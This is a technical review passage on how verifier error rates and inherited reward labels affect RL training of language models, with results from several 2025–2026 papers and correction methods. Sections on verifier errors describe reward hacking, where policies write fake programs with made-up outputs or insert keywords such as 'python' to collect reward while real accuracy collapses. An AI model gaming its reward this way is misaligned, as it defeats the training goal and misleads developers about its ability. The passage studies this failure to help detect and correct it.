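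Rewards from a verifier have two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the direction of learning depends on the difference between them:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

They analysed GRPO, a common training method in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A right answer earns an average reward equal to the TPR and a wrong one an average equal to the FPR, so right answers lead by $J$. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards and $p$ the policy's share of wrong answers, then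 in the simplest case

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

When $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and a lower positive $J$ only slows this. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. If a verifier reverses each verdict with the same probability $\varepsilon$, $J$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink a preference.

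The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly changing the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
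| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changes at $J = 0$, as predicted. At $J = 0.3$, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't test the prediction that noisy training eventually catches up. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly severe for a verifier only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero even when they might have been right.

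According to their analysis, a KL penalty makes the policy settle at an intermediate share of wrong answers. When $J$ is negative, that share is still higher than the starting model's, so the penalty limits the damage from a misleading reward but doesn't prevent it.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 small Python problems. Trained with reliable tests, it scored 0.890 on 90 other problems. When each prompt had up to a 20% chance of having the verdicts on all its answers reversed, the score fell by less than one point on average, though the confidence interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points. The score fell by two points at 30% and substantially at 40% and above.

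The same error rate did more harm when the errors affected single answers rather than whole groups. With 10% errors, the final score was 0.883 when they reversed the labels of whole groups and 0.863 when they reversed single labels, though the second figure comes from only two runs. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers to a prompt are right, reversing every label leaves the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Reversing one label gives that answer an advantage of −2.6, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct answer.

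The researchers drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so errors on the same prompt could cancel over time. They also replaced the tests with AI judges, whose mistakes might not cancel. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Real tests gave 0.900, and the score before training was 0.487. These were single runs, but even the weaker judge produced a large improvement.

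*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards, in this case from AI judges that grade answers against a list of criteria. It compares a cheap judge with a better one on the same answers, but cautions that their agreement doesn't show that either is correct. For example, if both judges prefer written detail that listeners find tedious, comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

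### When errors stop or reverse learning

A high $J$ can hide an exploitable error. Suppose a policy normally works through arithmetic problems and gets 60% right. In 1% of its answers, it writes a fake program with an invented result, and gets 5% of these right. The verifier's only mistake is to accept every fake program. It accepts all right answers and 2.3% of wrong ones, so $J$ starts at 0.98. But fake programs earn a reward of 1, while ordinary answers earn 0.6 on average, so training shifts the policy towards fake programs and its real accuracy falls towards 5%.

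Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, saw much the same thing in an experiment. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built specific errors into the verifier:

| Verifier's error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a certain format | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
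| Accepts answers close to the right one | accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | accuracy collapses to near zero |

Rejecting a format did little lasting harm because the models could stop using it and still earn rewards for correct answers. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models soon earned full reward on almost every attempt, so the reward no longer favored exact answers.

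The two keywords led to different results because the models' other behavior differed. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and still reasoned mostly correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a program and made up its output. The verifier's initial false-positive rate didn't predict the outcome. Some errors that were very rare at first led to collapse, and in one comparison the verifier with the higher error rate did less harm. An inherited reward could show the same pattern if it overrates something that is still rare in the target outputs.

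Label errors can also do lasting harm when the same questions are mislabeled every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a claim that a model could learn mathematics from entirely incorrect reference answers. At least 16% of those "incorrect" answers were right. Zhu and Kang removed them and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than a model trained on correct answers, and about the same as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

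The wrong reference answers came from the same model before training, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct reference answers, while its reasoning became shorter and its attempts less varied. A rising reward therefore indicated that the model was repeating its old mistakes.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They checked 600 examples from a public dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 (62%) that had errors. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected set. These errors did less harm than flipping 62% of preference labels, which would reverse learning because a flipped label always rewards the worse output. A wrong reference query gives a reward only if the model produces the same wrong result, so it often gives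 no reward.

Corrections that assume random errors didn't reliably recover the loss. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers gave the correction the true error rate, but with half of the reference answers wrong, it still did no better overall than ordinary GRPO. Robust DPO also brought no gain in the language-model experiments by Nishimori and colleagues. Plesner and colleagues measured milder losses with errors that changed each time, which may explain much of the difference.

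### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether that accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25%.

The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of the Tülu 3 chatbot before preference training. They scored the chosen answers on seven tests, including mathematics, code and factual questions. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose.

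They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Before training, the chatbot's average score on nine tests was 54.1. The table groups the reward models by the model they started from and the data they learned from. The last column gives the best result from any checkpoint.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
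| Tülu-based, trained on Tülu labels, some with added data (nine models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu-based, trained on flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu-based, trained on flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu-based, trained on flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu-based, trained on a different label set (two models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

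Among the nine matched reward models, a benchmark lead of up to 19 points made almost no difference to the trained policy. Accuracy did matter at the low end, where a reward model that scored close to chance left the policy unchanged and one far below chance made it much worse. These results fit the analysis by Rad and colleagues, in which learning stops at $J = 0$ and reverses below it.

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best answers, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. The two model families, Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, started from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. A slightly weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. The policies also improved less when the reward models were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

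Malik and colleagues don't explain why the mismatch matters so much. One possible reason is that the reward model scores only the starting policy's own outputs when choosing among 16 answers, while PPO moves the policy towards answers no one has checked. Meta's version 12 had the highest reward win rate but failed with users. But a mismatch isn't always harmful, since reward models from another language sometimes produced better policies than native ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

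Reward models also rank outputs from related models slightly higher. The researchers had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Tülu-based reward models ranked Tülu's answers higher than Llama- and Qwen-based reward models did, and the other two groups likewise ranked answers from their related models higher. The effect remained when the researchers compared reward models trained on the same data.

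A bias toward one model family should mostly cancel out if every candidate answer comes from the same policy. It matters when a developer compares outputs from different models, for example to label pairs or to decide whether a new model beats the old one. Answers from the favored family can then win over better ones.

### Image rewards as judges of inpainting

In *inpainting*, a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general image scorers can supply preference labels for this task. A generator made 16 versions of each masked picture, and one of nine scorers rated them. The researchers then trained the generator with DPO, using the highest-scoring version as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. They also tried an ensemble that averaged the nine scorers' rankings.

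They trained two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and had GPT-4 grade the results from 0 to 100. On 500 pairs, GPT-4 chose the same picture as human volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 77–82% for four of the scorers. The table shows GPT-4's grades on the BrushBench and EditBench benchmarks for some of the labels.

| Source of labels | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX, BrushBench | FLUX, EditBench |
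|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| Aesthetic | 81.6 | 58.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| ensemble of nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

Most of the scorers helped, though many of the gains were small. VQAScore, which uses a model to check whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, gave no improvement. PickScore worked best for BrushNet, where HPSv2 added little, but HPSv2 worked best for FLUX.

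Shen and colleagues attribute this to the scorers' biases. HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright pictures with vivid colors and many details, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim, simple and muted ones. Training with HPSv2 made BrushNet's pictures garish because they were already vivid, but it improved FLUX's pictures, which were plain. A systematic error can therefore help or harm depending on the starting policy, and a bias that helps at first may do harm once training has changed the policy enough.

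When the researchers used HPSv2's labels and increased the amount of training or the number of candidates, the grades from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic improved, but GPT-4's grades eventually fell sharply. The researchers suspect that the first four scorers share some biases. If so, checking one inherited reward against another can make over-optimization look like progress.

The ensemble was never the best in the table, but it came second in three of the four columns and didn't require matching a scorer to the generator. With more candidates and more training, it gave the best results for both generators. Averaging probably cancelled the opposite biases of scorers such as HPSv2 and PickScore. Averaging can't cancel a bias that all nine scorers share. The study tested only still images and DPO.

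## How can inherited labels be checked and corrected?

A few hundred new judgments of target outputs can show how often inherited labels are wrong. Correcting the errors is harder. Some methods use only the old labels to help a reward model handle unfamiliar outputs, but fixing systematic label errors requires new information about what people prefer.

### How many fresh judgments a check needs

To check inherited labels, a developer can draw $n$ target pairs at random, have people judge them, and count how often the inherited label names the same winner. If the true agreement rate is $p$, the 95% confidence interval extends this far on either side of the estimate:

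$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a margin of five points, the developer therefore needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

which is about 250 pairs if agreement is near 80% and 385 if it is near 50%, the worst case. Halving the margin takes four times as many. At the earlier estimate of $4 for a reliable judgment of two recordings, 385 pairs would cost about $1,540, compared with $160,000 for relabeling a collection the size of HelpSteer3.

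The formula assumes the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same prompt tend to have similar errors, so judging one pair from each of 250 prompts is better than judging ten pairs from each of 25.

Like the flip rate, the agreement rate needs a baseline. If two panels of listeners agree on 82% of pairs, inherited labels that match the first panel on 80% are nearly as good as newly collected ones.

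### Which outputs to judge

The pairs used for the check should come from the current policy. As Le and colleagues point out, held-out source pairs only show whether a reward model learned the source preferences. Outputs from before training can also mislead. A sample of 250 pairs from the starting model would probably miss the padding that appeared in nearly every answer after training in the earlier example. Since the policy keeps changing, the developer has to repeat the check during training.

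An AI judge's error rates measured on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges that mark answers right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B.

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true share of right answers as

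$$\frac{\text{share accepted} - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

but using one model's error rates for another can make the estimate worse. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 60%. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from both, but 50% of A's wrong answers and 80% of B's. It therefore accepts 78% of A's answers and 86% of B's. If the developer uses A's error rates for both, the formula gives 70% for A and 90% for B, so the worse model's apparent lead grows from 8 points to 20. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in the biology data, with a confidence interval that excluded the true direction.

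The developer should also split the pairs by features that the source outputs couldn't show. In the earlier video example, labels based on appearance were right for 90% of all pairs but only 50% of those that viewers judged by motion. A random sample of 250 pairs would contain only about 50 motion pairs, so the agreement rate for those pairs would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Optical flow can identify pairs that differ strongly in movement before anyone judges them, so the developer can sample more of these. To get the overall rate, the developer weights each group's rate by its share of the policy's outputs. For speech, an obvious split is by whether the prompt depends on the previous turn, since the winner changed about twice as often when it did.

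### Combining fresh and inherited labels

Inherited labels can make an estimate more precise even if they are biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of predictions. Let $Y$ be a fresh label and $f$ the inherited one, with $n$ pairs that have both and $N$ others that have only $f$. The estimate of the average fresh label is

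$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-Y_j\big)$$

The first term is the average inherited label, and the second subtracts its bias, measured on the pairs with fresh labels. If both sets are random samples of the same outputs, the bias cancels on average, however inaccurate the inherited labels are.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often listeners prefer a new voice model to the old one. A reward model trained on text scores the new version higher on 62% of 10,000 pairs. On another 250 pairs, the reward model scores it higher on 60%, while listeners prefer it on 52%. The reward model therefore overestimates listeners' preference by 8 points, and subtracting this from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 54%. If the reward model and the listeners agree on 80% of the 250 pairs, the margin of error is 5.5 points, compared with 6.2 for the listeners'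 judgments alone.

Poor predictions can make the interval wider than it would be with fresh labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how much the predictions count:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average fresh label, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average predictions on the large and small sets. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the fresh labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it equals the earlier estimate. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.60, which gives an estimate of 53.2% with a margin of 5.0 points. Without the predictions, listeners would need to judge about 390 pairs to reach that precision.

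Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that with many predictions, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between predictions and human judgments. They tested the approach on six datasets of machine translations. If each side wins about half the pairs and the inherited and fresh labels disagree on a share $\varepsilon$, the saving is $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$:

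| Agreement with fresh labels | Fresh labels saved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 64% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 53% | 0.4% |

Readers and listeners agree 53% of the time, so inherited labels are almost useless for this purpose. With $\lambda$ fixed at one, they would widen the interval by about 37%.

Better statistical methods can't increase these savings much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the tuned method is essentially optimal among unbiased methods that don't model individual prompts. They also prove that it saves at most half of the fresh labels if the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but at a rate no higher than the evaluated model's own score. This is likely when an older model judges a better one. Even with 90% agreement, the judge's bias could make a measured win rate 10 points too high or too low.

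Prediction-powered inference corrects for both wrong labels and unfamiliar outputs, because the fresh judgments measure the total error whatever its cause. But it corrects only an average, so individual outputs still get the same scores and the policy can still exploit the reward model's errors.

### Giving old pairs new weights

Several methods from earlier sections correct the training itself. Robust losses allow for random label errors, representation anchoring limits the damage from training on one dataset, motion rewards add a quality that photographs lack, and StalePO protects a new model's better outputs from old corrections. Importance weighting addresses unfamiliar outputs by giving more weight to old pairs that resemble what the current policy produces.

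*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why standard training needs correction. A reward model usually can't represent people's preferences exactly, so it learns the best approximation for the outputs in its data, which may not be the best one for the policy's later outputs. In the earlier length example, the constant value per token that best fits short answers is positive, but zero would be best for answers that all exceed 500 tokens. The estimate is statistically inconsistent for the new outputs, because it doesn't approach the best value even with unlimited data.

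The method, OCRM, multiplies each old pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the model that wrote the answers and $\pi_i$ is the current policy. If the current policy is four times as likely to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the pair counts double. The derivation assumes that people would judge a given pair the same way whichever model wrote it. Weighting therefore helps with unfamiliar outputs but doesn't correct wrong labels.

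The researchers train a reward model on the old pairs and use it to train the policy on 100,000 samples. They then compute weights from the updated policy, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. At each stage they also change the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

A larger reward model labeled the pairs and judged the results in place of people. After three stages, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three runs. For a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the rates were 75.4% and 47.3%. Gains on short chatbot answers were only about three points. The full procedure took 19% longer than PPO.

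Single runs with the smaller policy show where the gains on summaries came from:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with its reward-predicting network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL penalty alone gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points. It is uncertain how much of the rest came from the weights, because the researchers made them nearly equal by raising each to the power 0.001. A pair with a raw weight of a million then counts at most 1.4% more than a pair with a raw weight of one. The paper reports no run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, so retraining itself may explain part of the gain.

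Flattening the weights introduces some bias, but raw weights can be too uneven to use. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, keeping the same guarantee requires four times as many pairs. Suppose 40 pairs out of 40,000 have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of one. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the collection is equivalent to about 160 equally weighted pairs.

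Weighting fails completely when the source and target don't overlap. A video generator never produces a photograph, so every pair of photographs would get a weight of zero. A language model gives every possible text some probability, but if the labeled answers are all short, there are no long ones to weight more heavily.

An older method, WPO, doesn't need the source model's probabilities because it uses only the current policy's. Its adjustment is correct only if the source model was equally likely to write every answer. In the same experiments, WPO beat ordinary DPO in three of six comparisons.

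### Learning from new outputs without judgments

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, use the policy's new answers without collecting judgments of them. They observed that as training continues, a reward model tends to give nearly equal scores to different answers to the same prompt. Their method, MetaRM, measures the spread of scores among $k$ new answers $s_1, \dots, s_k$ as

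$$D = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(\lvert r(x,s_i)-r(x,s_j)\rvert\big)$$

Each training step then has two parts, where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ for the usual loss on the old pairs:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla D(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

The first part temporarily changes the parameters to spread out the scores of the new answers. The second calculates, at those temporary parameters, a change that would improve the fit to the old pairs, then applies it to the original parameters. Dou and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns more from the old pairs that also help it tell the new answers apart.

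The MetaRM experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and alternated between adapting the reward model and training the policy. On 100 prompts per task, human evaluators preferred MetaRM's answers to those of ordinary PPO by 67% to 5% for helpfulness, 58% to 18% for harmlessness and 54% to 27% for summaries, with the rest ties. These figures are for MetaRM's best round, the third or fourth, so they probably overstate its advantage. On a different kind of data, MetaRM won 39–40% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18–26%.

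After the best round, win rates against the starting model fell by 4 to 8 points. With 100 prompts, each drop could be due to chance, but win rates fell on all three tasks.

MetaRM's main weakness is that $D$ doesn't depend on which answer gets the higher score. If two videos differ only in flicker, rewarding flicker spreads their scores as far apart as penalizing it does. The reward model must learn from the old pairs whether flicker is good or bad, and it can't if those pairs are photographs, which don't flicker. Dou and colleagues found that the reward model was about as accurate on the old kind of pairs as with ordinary training, but they didn't measure its accuracy on the new answers. MetaRM can help with unfamiliar outputs if the old pairs contain the relevant information, but it doesn't correct wrong labels.

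### Adding a few target labels

Fresh judgments of target outputs can correct both failures, because people judge the right outputs by the right standard. Inherited labels can reduce how many fresh judgments are needed. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) analyse a two-step method in *Strength from Weakness*. A model first learns features of the outputs from $m$ weak labels, which are easy to collect but imperfect. A second model then uses those features to learn from $n$ strong labels, which are labels for the target task.

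With strong labels alone, the excess error (the error beyond that of the best available model) typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many labels. With enough weak labels, it can shrink almost as fast as $1/n$, so ten times as many are enough. If the error on the weak task falls as $m^{-a}$ and the number of weak labels grows as $n^b$, the bound is roughly

$$\frac{\log n}{n} + \frac{1}{n^{ab}}$$

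In the usual case, $a$ is one half. If the weak labels are categories, such as which output won, the fast rate then requires $b = 2$, so a developer who doubles the strong labels must quadruple the weak ones. For numerical weak labels, such as ratings, their count must grow as $n^4$, where $n$ is the number of strong labels.

The proof requires the weak and strong tasks to be closely related. Some set of features must predict the weak labels and make the strong labels highly predictable. Changes to the features that don't hurt predictions of the weak labels must also have little effect on predictions of the strong ones. Video labels based on appearance violate this second condition, because features can leave out motion and still predict those labels perfectly.

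The theorem also assumes that the weak and strong labels apply to the same kind of output, so it covers wrong labels but not unfamiliar outputs. Answers that some people read and others hear contain the same words, so the theorem might apply to them, provided that readers' choices depend on the features that matter to listeners.

Robinson and colleagues tested the method on image classification. Their weak labels came from a network that was right 90% of the time, with errors that depended on the image. With $n$ strong labels alone, the error fell as $n^{-0.46}$. When they added weak labels whose number grew as the square of $n$, it fell as $n^{-0.97}$. At these rates, ten times as many strong labels would cut the error about ninefold instead of threefold. With random errors in the weak labels, the exponent improved from 0.45 to 0.81. Systematic errors didn't prevent fast learning here, probably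 because the network still learned most of the features it needed from the weak labels.

More recently, *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to reward models. A language model first learned to write both answers in each of 400,000 pairs, without the labels, and then learned to choose between them. The researchers adapted the resulting reward model to particular tasks with 1,000 to 3,000 labels each. With 3,000 labels for summaries, its results were comparable to those from training on 92,000.

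*WorldPM* (2025) trained reward models on 15 million preferences from public forums, then fine-tuned them on sets of 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human judgments. Starting from the forum-trained model improved results by more than 5% on many tests. More forum data made the models better at spotting deceptive answers, and larger models also improved on questions with definite answers. Scores on subjective preferences showed no such trend, so more forum data may not help much where the target depends on taste.

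With few target labels, a large reward model can easily overfit. *FLoRA* (2025) reduces this risk by freezing the inherited model and training only a small set of added weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, for example, adding the product of a 4,096 by 8 table and an 8 by 4,096 table means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Such a small correction can change how the model weighs features it already detects, but may not enable it to detect motion.

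A developer who fine-tunes a model on the fresh labels can't use the same labels to check it, because the model may have memorized them. Holding some out for checking solves this but leaves fewer for training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) instead divides the labels into several parts and trains one model for each part on all the others. It then uses each model's errors on the part it wasn't trained on to correct for bias, so every label contributes to both training and checking. The resulting estimates were consistently more precise than those from setting aside a fixed share of the labels for training.
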